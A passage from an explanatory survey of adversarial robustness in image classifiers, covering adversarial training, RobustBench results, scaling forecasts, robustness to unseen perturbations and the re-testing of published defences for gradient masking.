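The correct class's lead is 1 at the original image and falls at first, so the gradient correctly indicates that this direction is dangerous. Halfway along the step, the lead is −1 and the network misclassifies the image. At the end of the step, the lead is 1 again. FGSM tests only this end point, so training gets no misclassified example from which to correct the dip. An attack that moves a quarter of the way at a time reaches a lead of −0.5 after its first step.

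Wong and colleagues' fix is to start the attack at a random point, which makes some of the training examples land inside the dip. A pixel value that the attack raises starts anywhere from 8/255 below its original value to 8/255 above, then rises by 10/255, the step they used. The three in eight values that start more than 2/255 below the original stop short of the edge of the budget. With a longer step of 16/255, every value reaches the edge, so the perturbation always ends at full size, as it does without a random start. This fits the collapse to 0.00% that they saw at that step length.

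One-step training with the shorter step also gives robustness under AutoAttack. RobustBench lists Wong and colleagues' small network at 83.34% clean accuracy and 43.21% robust accuracy, and the latter is almost as high as that of Mądry and colleagues' larger network. The attack that needs the least computation can therefore be good enough for training, provided that the designer tests with a stronger one. The leading CIFAR-10 networks nevertheless train on ten-step attacks.

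### The record on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

As of April 2026, a network by Bartoldson and colleagues ranks first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. An ordinary network on the same list has 94.78% clean and 0.0% robust accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists the same network first.

Some accounts, including *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), instead call a network with an added component named MeanSparse the most robust, with an AutoAttack score of 75.28%. RobustBench ranks networks by the best known robust accuracy, which also takes into account attacks that outsiders have designed for a particular defence. One such attack lowers the MeanSparse network's robust accuracy to 73.10%.

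Neither list includes the transformer of Wu and colleagues, which reached 95.76% accuracy on clean images and 74.97% under AutoAttack. An image transformer divides the picture into small squares and processes each one using information from all the others. Nothing in its design obviously hides the gradient, so there is no special reason to distrust the score, but nobody appears to have submitted the network to the leaderboard.

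The highest AutoAttack score on ImageNet at 4/255 in Bunzel's comparison is 62.12%, with 78.80% clean accuracy. This score is again from MeanSparse, applied to a large transformer, so it may be too high. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% with a model of a billion parameters and a billion training images. To keep the computation manageable, it starts with less intensive training and leaves the intensive adversarial training for a final stage.

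### What more training images add

Schmidt and colleagues' theorem gives a reason to expect robust accuracy to improve with more data, and on CIFAR-10 it has. RobustBench has several entries that use the same architecture, WideResNet-70-16, but different training images. WideResNet-70-16 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image. It has 70 layers and 16 times as many filters per layer as the basic design.

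| Images added to CIFAR-10's own | Year | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | 2020 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Further photographs | 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 1 million synthetic | 2021 | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| 100 million synthetic | 2021 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million synthetic, newer generator | 2023 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Robust accuracy rises by more than 13 points and clean accuracy by eight, though the images don't account for the whole gain because the training recipes also differ in other details. Adding data can improve both kinds of accuracy, whereas adjusting β mostly trades one for the other.

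The synthetic images come from diffusion models. For the networks in the table, these models were trained only on the CIFAR-10 training images, so their output contains no new information about what a cat looks like. Yet a network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained entirely on synthetic images reached 71.7% robust accuracy, slightly above the record at the time. Wu and colleagues varied the share of synthetic images used to train a transformer and measured its robust accuracy with a 40-step PGD attack. When the share rose from zero to nine in ten, clean accuracy rose from 77.16% to 94.40% and robust accuracy from 56.85% to 73.77%.

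It isn't settled why synthetic images help so much. The usual explanation is image quality, because newer generators give better results. Huang and colleagues doubt that quality is the essential factor and point out that synthetic images are easier to classify than real ones. They also use the diffusion model's internal description of an image, a long list of numbers that it computes while removing noise. They add a loss term that pulls the classifier's internal description of the attacked image towards the diffusion model's description of the original with only a little noise added. The diffusion model isn't needed after training.

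This improved every network they tried, but by less when there were already many synthetic images:

| Synthetic images | Network | Gain in clean accuracy | Gain in robust accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| None | WideResNet-34-10 | 4.56 points | 2.44 points |
| 1 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 1.20 points | 0.74 points |
| 20 million | WideResNet-28-10 | 0.73 points | 0.55 points |
| 50 million | Transformer | 0.78 points | 0.72 points |

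A control experiment replaced the diffusion model's representation with that of a network trained to classify noisy images. Robust accuracy fell from 64.09% to 62.62%, below the 63.35% that the same training reached with neither. So training on noisy images does not explain the benefit, and learning to generate images seems to matter.

On ImageNet, four million synthetic images raised a convolutional network's robust accuracy from 49.40% to 54.34%, and the diffusion model's descriptions raised it further to 56.42%. A transformer's robust accuracy rose from 51.62% to 54.88% and then to 55.53%.

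### What architecture adds

The most reliable architectural change is to make the network bigger. Four RobustBench entries from 2021 come from the same paper and use the same training set, which includes a million synthetic images. A network with about 11 million parameters has 56.66% robust accuracy, one with 36 million has 60.73%, and one with 267 million has 64.20%. A deeper network with about 415 million has 64.58%. The direction of this trend agrees with Bubeck and Sellke's law, but with the same data, the gain from each extra parameter shrinks quickly as the network grows.

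Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 vision models from various groups, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. On average, ten times as much data lowered the attacks' success rate by 3.2%, and a model ten times as large lowered it by 13.4%. But the models also differ in their training objectives and in how carefully their images were selected, and some models trained on smaller, curated datasets beat others trained on far more data. For adversarial training, comparisons that keep the training recipe fixed are better evidence, and in those comparisons the amount of data matters much more.

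Changes of design have added less than changes of size. Three networks trained on 50 million synthetic images for the same length of time make a fairly clean comparison:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| The same, redesigned for robustness | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| Transformer with a third of the parameters | 94.35% | 71.31% |

The transformer is ahead by about half a point of robust accuracy and one point of clean accuracy, and uses a little over half as much computation per image. It also depends more on its training conditions. Without synthetic images, its clean accuracy was only 77.16%, as noted above. With the optimiser (the rule for turning gradients into weight changes) that WideResNets normally use, it was 75.06%. Switching the optimiser made almost no difference to a WideResNet. Earlier researchers who found transformers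 unsuited to robust training on CIFAR-10 may have had too little data or used the wrong optimiser.

The design of a network's first layers, its stem, also affects robustness. Many recent networks begin by cutting the image into separate squares and turning each into a list of numbers in a single step. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) found that replacing this step with several convolutions, which process the image gradually and in overlapping regions, significantly improved the robustness of both transformers and modern convolutional networks.

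The evidence on activation functions is weaker. An activation function is the rule that each hidden unit applies to its input, such as replacing negative values with zero. One RobustBench entry uses an activation function whose shape can be adjusted during training, and reaches 61.55% with about six million synthetic images. Networks of the same size with ordinary activations reach 60.73% with one million images and 63.38% with 100 million, so the new function could be contributing almost nothing. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports a larger effect. Its component raised a small network's accuracy against a combination of standard attacks by 4.99 points, with a modest loss of clean accuracy. That would be a substantial gain for such a small change, but similar components have a discouraging record.

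### Components added to a finished network

MeanSparse is a component that a designer adds to a network after adversarial training. It records each feature's average value over the training images. When a new image produces a value close to that average, MeanSparse replaces the value with the average. The idea is that small deviations from the average carry little information about the image, but an attacker can exploit them.

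The replacement also makes the output flat near the average, so the gradient there is zero and a gradient-based attack gets no signal from that feature. An attacker who knows about the component can compute gradients as if it were a smooth function, while still testing each perturbation on the real network. RobustBench lists results of this attack on three MeanSparse networks, two for CIFAR-10 and one for CIFAR-100. The table also includes an older defence that added a block based on differential equations to a trained network.

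| Added component | Images | Before adding it | After, AutoAttack | After, best known attack |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Differential-equation block | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all four cases, the component improved robustness as measured by AutoAttack, but under the better attack the network was less robust than without the component. This happened even though Croce and colleagues screen entries to RobustBench. They accept only defences that generally have usable gradients, involve no randomness and run no search while classifying, because defences that break these rules often just make attacks harder to carry out. A gain of one or two points under AutoAttack is therefore poor evidence that a new component helps,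 particularly one that flattens the network's response. This caution applies much less to extra training images, which do not change the network's architecture.

### A forecast of how far scale can go

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is low only because networks and training sets are too small. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images from generators of different quality. They then fitted formulas that predict the loss under attack from the number of parameters N, the number of images D and the quality of the images. This kind of formula, a scaling law, is familiar from work on language models. If the synthetic images were statistically perfect, their main formula would be

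$$\text{loss}=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}}+0.48$$

The first two terms shrink slowly as the network and the training set grow. Halving the first takes about 18 times as many parameters, and halving the second takes about 20 times as many images. The computation needed for training is proportional to N times D, so halving both terms takes about 370 times as much.

The last term, 0.48, never shrinks. Their measurements also show a nearly straight-line relation between loss and accuracy:

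$$\text{robust accuracy}\approx 1.26-0.75\times\text{loss}$$

A loss of 0.48 therefore corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%, the forecast ceiling for perfect synthetic images and unlimited computation. For the best of the imperfect generators they had, the formula's final term is about 0.56, which puts the ceiling near 84%. A more complicated formula, fitted to all the data, has a final term of 0.52 for perfect images, which puts the ceiling at about 87%. So the ceiling is uncertain by several points even if one accepts the approach, and it is extrapolated far beyond the networks they trained.

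The formulas were useful at the scales tested. They implied that the previous record network was too large for the amount of data it had seen. A network less than a third of its size, trained with the same computation on more images, reached 71.59%, about one point higher. With more computation, a WideResNet-94-16 that saw 500 million images, 300 million of them distinct, reached 73.71%, which still leads RobustBench.

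Training that network took a little over 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that coming close to the ceiling would take about 10³⁰, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. They conclude that progress requires better algorithms and architectures, because scaling the existing ones is infeasible.

### Attacked images that people also get wrong

A ceiling below 100% could be an artefact of the formulas, or some attacked images could no longer match their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three team members and GPT-4 classified the attacked versions, and the three people then classified the originals.

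On average, people classified about 64% of the 2,629 difficult images correctly. Assuming they would get the other 7,371 attacked images right, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the forecast ceiling. GPT-4's would be 85.31%.

An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four classifiers got it right, or if one person got it right with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images, or 7.3% of the whole test set, were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the people made the same wrong choice, for example because the attack had made a horse look like a dog. The rest were too unclear to show anything. Without the 727 images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49% instead of 73.71%.

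The gap between 73.71% and 100% consists of 2,629 images that the network got wrong. People could still recognise the right object in 1,902 of them. They would not count the network's answers on the other 727, about 28% of the gap, as failures.

The study had only three participants, all of whom knew the project. They also misclassified more than a tenth of the same images in unaltered form, so part of the 10% shortfall from perfect accuracy comes from photographs that were already hard to classify. The attack targeted the network, so the 90.46% does not measure how well people would do against an attack designed to fool them. The close match between the participants' average and the forecast ceiling may be partly luck, especially since another of the formulas gives a ceiling of 87%.

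This finding qualifies the argument from distances between classes. The gaps that Yang and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10 are large enough for a classifier to give every attacked image its original label at 8/255. But an attacked image of a horse can look like a dog without being close to any dog photograph in the dataset. If a classifier still labelled it a horse, the benchmark would count the label as correct, even though people would see a dog.

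Bartoldson and colleagues show that even the weaker ten-step attack used in training can make an image of a horse look partly like a dog, so adversarial training at this budget sometimes teaches the network a label that a person would reject.

Smaller budgets should largely avoid the problem, and networks do much better at them. Huang and colleagues' best transformer, trained at 8/255, has 95.13% clean accuracy and 72.03% robust accuracy at that budget. At 2/255 it keeps 91.74%, only 3.4 points below its clean accuracy, while AD-CERT keeps 68.39% at 2/255.

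### How the forecast has held up

The forecast of slow growth looks right so far. Wu and colleagues' 2025 transformer beat the 2024 record by 1.26 points. If each training pass covered 50,000 images, as is usual for CIFAR-10, the transformer trained on about 500 million images, counting repeats, the same number as the record network. It had only 50 million distinct synthetic images, so it would have trained on each of them several times. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted their formulas to WideResNets and said that other architectures needed testing. The transformer's higher score with fewer distinct images suggests that the constants in those formulas depend on the architecture.

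Longer training contributed more to that score than the switch to a transformer did. The large transformer reached 72.17% after 2,000 passes and 74.97% after 10,000. Huang and colleagues' use of diffusion models is another improvement that the formulas do not include, since it raises robust accuracy with the same images and network. Both results are far below 84% and even further below 90%, so the ceiling remains untested. The estimate of 10³⁰ operations is less reliable because it assumes the methods of 2024. With exponents as small as 0.24, a modest improvement in method can replace an enormous amount of computation.

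Scale has helped more visibly on ImageNet, where robust accuracy rose sharply to 71.0% with the billion-parameter model. None of these studies includes a comparable forecast or human check for that perturbation budget, so it is unclear how much further accuracy could rise.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually compare them with earlier robust networks, which makes it hard to see how much less accurate they are than ordinary ones. Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of 186 robust networks from RobustBench with that of ordinary networks. The table shows the average drop in clean accuracy relative to the best ordinary network on record and, where a published figure exists, to an ordinary network of the same architecture.

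| Images and budget | Robust networks | Mean clean accuracy | Loss against the best | Loss against the same architecture |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49% | 12.01 points | 7.92 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79% | 7.71 points | 4.04 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61% | 29.47 points | 13.96 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12% | 17.88 points | 8.52 points |

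The last column is the fairer measure of the loss from adversarial training itself, but it covers only 90 of the 186 networks. Bunzel compared most of the others with a related architecture. The WideResNet-70-16, for instance, is compared with a much smaller ordinary WideResNet, which probably makes the loss look smaller than it is.

These averages also include networks from as early as 2018, and the loss in clean accuracy has shrunk since. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 average 93.65% clean accuracy, 5.85 points below the best ordinary network. Wu and colleagues' transformer reaches 95.76%, more than the ordinary WideResNet on RobustBench (94.78%). The comparison favors the transformer, because only it trained on millions of synthetic images. It still shows that the conflict between accuracy and robustness in Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task sets no limit on CIFAR-10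 at the accuracies reached so far.

Robust networks are still much less accurate than ordinary ones on datasets with many classes. The ten most robust CIFAR-100 networks average 21.21 percentage points below the best ordinary network, and the ten most robust ImageNet networks average 13.06 points below. Part of the gap comes from the ordinary networks' better architectures and, in some cases, far larger training sets. Bunzel could not fully separate out these effects.

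Some designers recover clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) by combining the scores of a robust network and an ordinary one. The pair with the highest clean accuracy on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list has 95.23% clean and 68.06% robust accuracy. Another pair has 95.19% and 69.71%. Its clean accuracy is two points higher than that of the best single WideResNet of 2023, and its robust accuracy is one point lower.

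## Tests on simple changes the model was not trained against

Benchmarks usually test a network against the kind of change it trained on, most often small ℓ∞ changes, but an attacker can choose another kind. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) and *Universal Adversarial Training* (Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues, 2018) measured how well training against one kind of change protects against others on CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy under attack.

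| Change to the image | Ordinary network | Trained against ℓ∞ changes | Trained against this change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 0.0% | 71.0% | 71.0% |
| ℓ1, 7.8 | 0.0% | about 19% | 66.2% |
| Rotation up to 30° and shift up to 3 pixels | 5.9% | about 9% | about 83% |
| One pattern for all images, 8/255 | 9.2% | 86.1% | 91.8% |

The ℓ1 distance is the sum of the sizes of the changes to an image's pixel values, so a budget of 7.8 lets an attacker switch seven values from 0 to 1. The first three rows come from Tramèr and Boneh, who trained their ℓ∞ network against changes of up to 4/255 per value, while the network in the last row was trained against changes of up to 8/255. Training against ℓ∞ changes gave good protection against a single shared pattern, but little against the other two kinds of change.

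### Other distances and larger budgets

Training against ℓ∞ changes can also fail to protect a network from ℓ2 changes. Tramèr and Boneh trained an MNIST network that kept about 91% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 but only 11.3% at an ℓ2 budget of 2, barely more than an ordinary network's 8.5%. Its first layer filtered out pixel values below a threshold. Most pixels in a digit image are black, and an attacker limited to the ℓ∞ budget cannot raise them above the threshold, but an ℓ2 budget of 2 is enough to turn four black pixels white.

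This network looked robust to ℓ2 changes when Tramèr and Boneh tested it with gradient-based attacks. The gradient is zero below the threshold, so it gave those attacks no direction in which to change the input. Attacks that use only the network's outputs showed that the network was vulnerable to these changes.

Recent CIFAR-10 networks have a milder version of the problem. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, tested ten networks from RobustBench with several distance measures. Accuracy was 12.3 points below the standard score on average and 23.5 points below it for the worst measure, which was usually ℓ1. These figures need confirmation because they come from a single independent researcher, whose abstract wrongly gives 23.5 points as the gap between average and worst case. Talluri also cites a 2023 benchmark of 16 models, nine attacks and 20 strengths, in which accuracy under the worst attack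 was below random guessing.

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) found that the defences of the time gave little protection on ImageNet against attacks not used in training. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) reports that training against elastic deformations, which warp an image smoothly, sometimes even made networks less robust to other changes.

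A model can also be tested on changes of the same kind it was trained against, but larger. In 2018, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues wrote that no ImageNet network could resist ℓ∞ changes of 10/255 computed separately for each image. The standard ImageNet test today still uses only 4/255.

### Why protection fails to carry over

In high dimensions, different budgets allow mostly different changes. For a CIFAR-10 image, the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows every change with an ℓ2 length below 0.031, but the usual ℓ2 budget is 0.5, sixteen times as large. A random change within the ℓ∞ budget has an ℓ2 length of about 1.0 and an ℓ1 length of about 48, so practically none of the changes within that budget also fit an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 or an ℓ1 budget of 12.

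Training against one kind of change can give some robustness to another, even when the two overlap little. Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ1-trained network kept 53.4% accuracy against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4/255, far more than their ℓ∞-trained network kept against ℓ1 changes. But they also prove that robustness to one of these kinds of change can make robustness to the other impossible.

The proof reuses Tsipras and colleagues' task, which has one reliable feature and thousands of weak ones. The ℓ∞ attacker in that task can reverse all the weak features but cannot flip the reliable one. An attacker with an ℓ1 budget of 2 can flip the reliable feature between +1 and −1, but reversing 3,072 weak features would require a budget of about 333.

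Suppose the ℓ∞ attacker reverses the weak features of inputs from class +1. The weak features now indicate −1, while the reliable feature still usually indicates +1. If the ℓ1 attacker flips the reliable feature of inputs from class −1, the resulting inputs have exactly the same distribution as the first group. A classifier that labels 80% of the first group correctly therefore labels 80% of the second group incorrectly. The same holds with the classes exchanged, so accuracy averaged over the two attackers cannot exceed 50%, the accuracy of a classifier that always gives the same answer.

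A similar conflict arises between resisting small shifts and resisting ℓ∞ attacks. If the features form a grid, shifts of up to three pixels horizontally and vertically can move the reliable feature to any of 49 positions and hide it among the weak ones. A classifier can resist these shifts by ignoring those positions, but it then depends on the weak features, which an ℓ∞ attacker controls.

Tramèr and Boneh stress that this task is much simpler than tasks on real data. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on both kinds of change can resist both fairly well.

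### Training against several kinds at once

Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of training a model against several types of attack. In the first, they attacked each training image in every chosen way and trained on the version with the highest loss. In the second, they trained on all the versions. The table gives the first method's union accuracy, which is the share of images on which every attack fails.

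| Kinds of change | Trained on ℓ∞ only | Trained on both | Best possible without a conflict |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 16.4% | 61.1% | 66.2% |
| ℓ∞ and rotations with shifts | 8.7% | 65.7% | 71.0% |

The last column shows the lower of the two accuracies that separate, specialised networks achieve. Training on both kinds gains 45 to 57 points of union accuracy and falls about five points short of that ideal. The training time spent on attacks grows in proportion to the number of kinds. These networks also reached 100% accuracy on their training images, which Tramèr and Boneh suggest may mean they memorised the images instead of learning features that resist both attacks.

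Surprisingly, MNIST was harder. A network trained on ℓ∞, ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes together had only about 50% union accuracy, because training produced the same thresholds as before and only masked the gradient that the ℓ1 and ℓ2 training attacks used.

An attacker can also mix two kinds of change, using part of each budget. Against a linear classifier, mixing ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes gives the attacker no advantage, because half of each change has half its effect, and the sum cannot exceed the larger of the two full effects. The CIFAR-10 network behaved nearly the same way, with accuracy falling only from 61.1% to 58.0%. The effects of rotations do not add up like this, and mixing rotations with ℓ∞ changes lowered accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%. Training against each kind of change separately therefore does not cover every combination.

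Newer methods have improved on these results. *S2O* (2026) reports record union accuracy for a small CIFAR-10 network at two sets of budgets. The harder set is 8/255 for ℓ∞, 1.5 for ℓ2 and 12 for ℓ1. But scores from different papers are hard to compare, because *Generalist++* (2025) uses "union" for the average of ℓ∞ and ℓ2 accuracy. A network can have a reasonable average even if it fails completely on one type of change. Tramèr and Boneh's ℓ∞-trained network averages 40.0% over ℓ∞ changes and rotations, but its union accuracy is 8.7%.

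### Stickers and colours

A sticker changes a few pixels by a large amount. One that covers 5 by 5 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image can change 75 numbers by up to 1 each, giving an ℓ1 length of up to 75, an ℓ2 length of up to 8.7 and an ℓ∞ length of up to 1. These are all far beyond the usual budgets, so there is no particular reason to expect standard adversarial training to protect against stickers. *Natural Perturbed Training for General Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2021) found that the protection from adversarial training did not carry over to partly covered or warped images when the classes were very similar, such as models of car.

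Zimmerli and colleagues tested semi-transparent masks of repeated polygons, which resemble stickers but cover most of the picture. They did not search for the most harmful design. On an easy ten-class task, the hardest mask lowered an ordinary network's accuracy from 99.90% to 26.17%. A copy that had trained briefly on a fainter mask of a different shape scored 87.16%, compared with 93.33% for six people. This training also helped against masks of polygons with 5 or 20 sides, but much less against masks in new colours.

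A change to a photograph's colours can be described with only one or two numbers. Zimmerli and colleagues cite a 2018 attack that shifts hue and saturation but keeps brightness fixed, and lowers ordinary networks' accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10%. In their own tests, random hue shifts changed only 14.6% of an ordinary ImageNet network's correct answers. For the largest model in DINOv2, a family of vision models trained on 142 million selected images without labels, the figure was 2.1%. The two results used different images and networks, but a random shift is also a much weaker test than a search for the most damaging one.

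### Rotations as a family small enough to search

A rotation combined with a shift takes only three numbers to describe. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, allowed rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to about a tenth of the image's width. They tried 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, or 775 combinations per image. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) compared such a search with a finer grid of 7,500 combinations and found that accuracy was only slightly lower on the finer grid. The measured accuracy is therefore close to the true robust accuracy, and a stronger attack could not lower it much.

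Gradient-based attacks are poor at finding rotations and shifts that fool a network because the loss rises and falls many times as an image turns. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 200 gradient steps reduced accuracy to 62.69%, while trying ten random combinations of rotation and shift on each image reduced it to 20.13%. An attacker can run these random trials without the network's weights.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, worst of 775 | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, worst of 775 |
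|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary | 92.62% | 2.80% | 75.96% | 31.42% |
| Against ℓ∞ changes | 80.21% | 6.02% | – | – |
| Random rotations and shifts | 90.02% | 58.90% | 65.96% | 32.90% |
| Worst of ten random ones | 91.34% | 69.17% | 76.14% | 52.76% |
| Worst of ten, plus a vote | 93.40% | 81.52% | – | 56% |

For the fourth row, Engstrom and colleagues rotated and shifted each training image in ten random ways and trained on the version with the highest loss, which made training about six times slower. For the last row, they also had the network classify several randomly rotated copies of each test image and return the most common label. They trained the CIFAR-10 network for that row on a slightly wider range of rotations and shifts.

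On CIFAR-10, these methods removed most of the weakness without reducing clean accuracy. On MNIST, the best result was 98%. On ImageNet, even the best network lost about 20 points to the worst rotation. The theorem on attackers with k possible changes suggests that such a short list should need little extra data. But it assumes training that handles the whole list, and ten random tries will often miss the worst of the 775 changes. Engstrom and colleagues expect that a better search during training would help.

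Another option is to build the resistance into the architecture. Some convolutional networks respond to a rotated image with an equally rotated internal description. According to *Robustness of Similarity-based Positional Encoding Under Rotations* (2026), this property can be exact, but it restricts the design and is difficult to achieve in transformers, which label each part of an image with its position. Resistance to shifts is easier to build in. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) describes a transformer designed to be insensitive to shifts. This transformer also did better than others when the camera's view moved or the image shifted by a fraction of a pixel.

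Large general-purpose models have not solved the problem by themselves. *What DINO saw* (2026) tested DINOv2 on marking out the objects in photographs, scored from 0 to 1 by how well the marked regions match the true ones. It scored 0.762 on upright images, 0.760 when they were shifted with wrap-around, and 0.456 after a quarter turn. A quarter turn is much larger than the rotations above, though people can still recognise the objects.

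### One pattern for every image

A universal pattern is short to describe only in that the attacker uses the same one for all images. It is still a list of thousands of numbers, and nobody can try every possible list. But the attacker is much weaker than one who can choose a different pattern for each image, because the same pattern has to work on cats, trucks and airplanes.

Robustness to separate changes for each image always carries over to universal patterns within the same budget, because every such pattern is also an allowed change to each individual image. A network is therefore at least as accurate under the most damaging universal pattern as under the most damaging separate changes. This explains why ordinary adversarial training does so well in the first table, and *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (2018) also found it surprisingly effective.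 However, it lowers accuracy on clean images because it also prepares the network for much stronger attacks.

Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues instead keep one pattern throughout training and adjust it after every batch of images to raise the loss. This takes only twice as long as ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, their network reached 93.50% accuracy on clean images and 91.8% under a new universal pattern, compared with 87.25% and 86.1% for a network trained with PGD. On ImageNet at 10/255, the method raised accuracy under attack from 7.23% to 74.43% for one large network. AlexNet, an older and smaller network, improved from 3.9% to 42.0% but lost seven points of clean accuracy.

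Updating the pattern is essential, because training on fixed ones brings only a marginal benefit, as *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021) confirms.

Universal patterns can therefore be largely removed in practice, at least against the attacks tried so far, but ordinary adversarial examples remain. The CIFAR-10 network that had 91.8% accuracy under universal patterns had only 17.21% when the attacker could compute a separate change for each image.

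Undefended models are still vulnerable. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) describes patterns that made several medical image models much less accurate, including models the attacker had not used to build the patterns. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) tests a defence against a group of attacks that includes universal patterns. The defence raised average CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack from 22.41% to 78.27% across eleven pretrained models, though the attacker had only partial knowledge of the system.

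### Whether more training data helps

All the defences above train on the change they are meant to resist. Zimmerli and colleagues asked whether larger training sets make models more robust to changes that nobody trained them on. They applied six kinds of change to ImageNet photographs or similar pictures:

- random shifts in hue, saturation, contrast or brightness
- two families of geometric masks
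- new backgrounds behind the original objects
- common corruptions such as blur, noise and fog
- artistic versions of the objects, such as paintings and embroidery

The measure is the share of a model's correct answers that become wrong, averaged over the six kinds. The declines given earlier, 3.2 for ten times as much data and 13.4 for a model ten times as large, are in percentage points on this measure.

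The figure for data probably overstates the effect of data, because models with more data also tend to be larger. When Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, a tenfold increase in data was associated with a gain of only 0.46 points, while the figure for model size hardly changed, at 12.53. Going from the smallest training set in the study to the largest would improve results by about 13 points under the earlier estimate for data, but only about 2 under the joint one.

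The study also provides little evidence about deliberate attacks, because its changes are fixed or random and nobody searched for the version that would fool a particular model. In Engstrom and colleagues' tests, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network had 60.93% accuracy under a random rotation and shift but 2.80% under the worst one.

The largest DINOv2 model had the best average in the study, with only 10.3% of its correct answers changed, and the second largest came close. But *Robustness Tokens* (2025) reports that the second largest model's accuracy on ImageNet falls from about 86% on clean images to 1.8% under AutoAttack.

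## Attempts to break published defences

The designers of a new defence are usually the first to attack it, and a weak attack makes any defence look robust. Since 2017, other researchers have re-tested published defences in batches, using adaptive attacks, which are designed for each defence with full knowledge of how it works. Most of the claimed robustness disappeared, usually because the defence had made adversarial examples hard to find without removing them.

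### How a defence can hide adversarial examples

A single-pixel example can illustrate gradient masking. Suppose the pixel has a value of 100 and the network scores the correct label 1 point above the next-highest label. Each increase of 1 in the pixel's value reduces this lead by 0.2, so the network is wrong for every value above 105. An attacker who can change the value by up to 8 computes the gradient at 100, finds that brightening the pixel reduces the lead, and raises the value past 105 to cause a misclassification.

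The designer then adds a layer that rounds the pixel to the nearest even number. The lead now changes in steps: it is 1 for values from 99 to 101, 0.6 up to 103, 0.2 up to 105 and −0.2 up to 107. The network is still wrong for every value above 105, so the layer has removed no adversarial examples. But the lead is constant within each step, so its slope at 100 is zero, and an attack that follows the slope never moves. An attacker can still find that the lead falls by comparing its values at 100 and 104, or by ignoring the rounding when computing the slope.

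*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a design can obfuscate the gradients an attacker uses. Rounding shatters the gradient, meaning the computed value is missing or wrong. Randomness changes the gradient each time the attacker measures it, so a single measurement may point the wrong way. A long chain of computations can make the gradient vanish or explode. If each of 100 steps shrinks it by a tenth, less than 0.003% of it remains.

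### Telling masking from robustness

A network that masks its gradient can score as well under a standard attack as one that is really robust. Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest the attack is at fault:

- a one-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps
- an attacker without the weights does better than one who has them
- attacks fail on some images even with an unlimited budget
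- random search finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss
- a larger budget does not raise the success rate

The staircase would show the third sign, because an attack that never moves gains nothing from an unlimited budget. Some designers have since treated the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence does not mask its gradient. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that the list does not cover every case.

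*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) describes a more direct check, which tests the attack on a network that certainly has adversarial examples. The evaluator replaces the original network's last layer and trains the new layer so that every image has an adversarial example within the budget, then runs the same attack. If the attack misses some of them, it is too weak to support a claim that the original network is robust.

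Passing these checks does not prove that a defence is robust. Without a certificate, the best evidence is that people who understood the defence tried hard to break it and failed.

### Ten detectors

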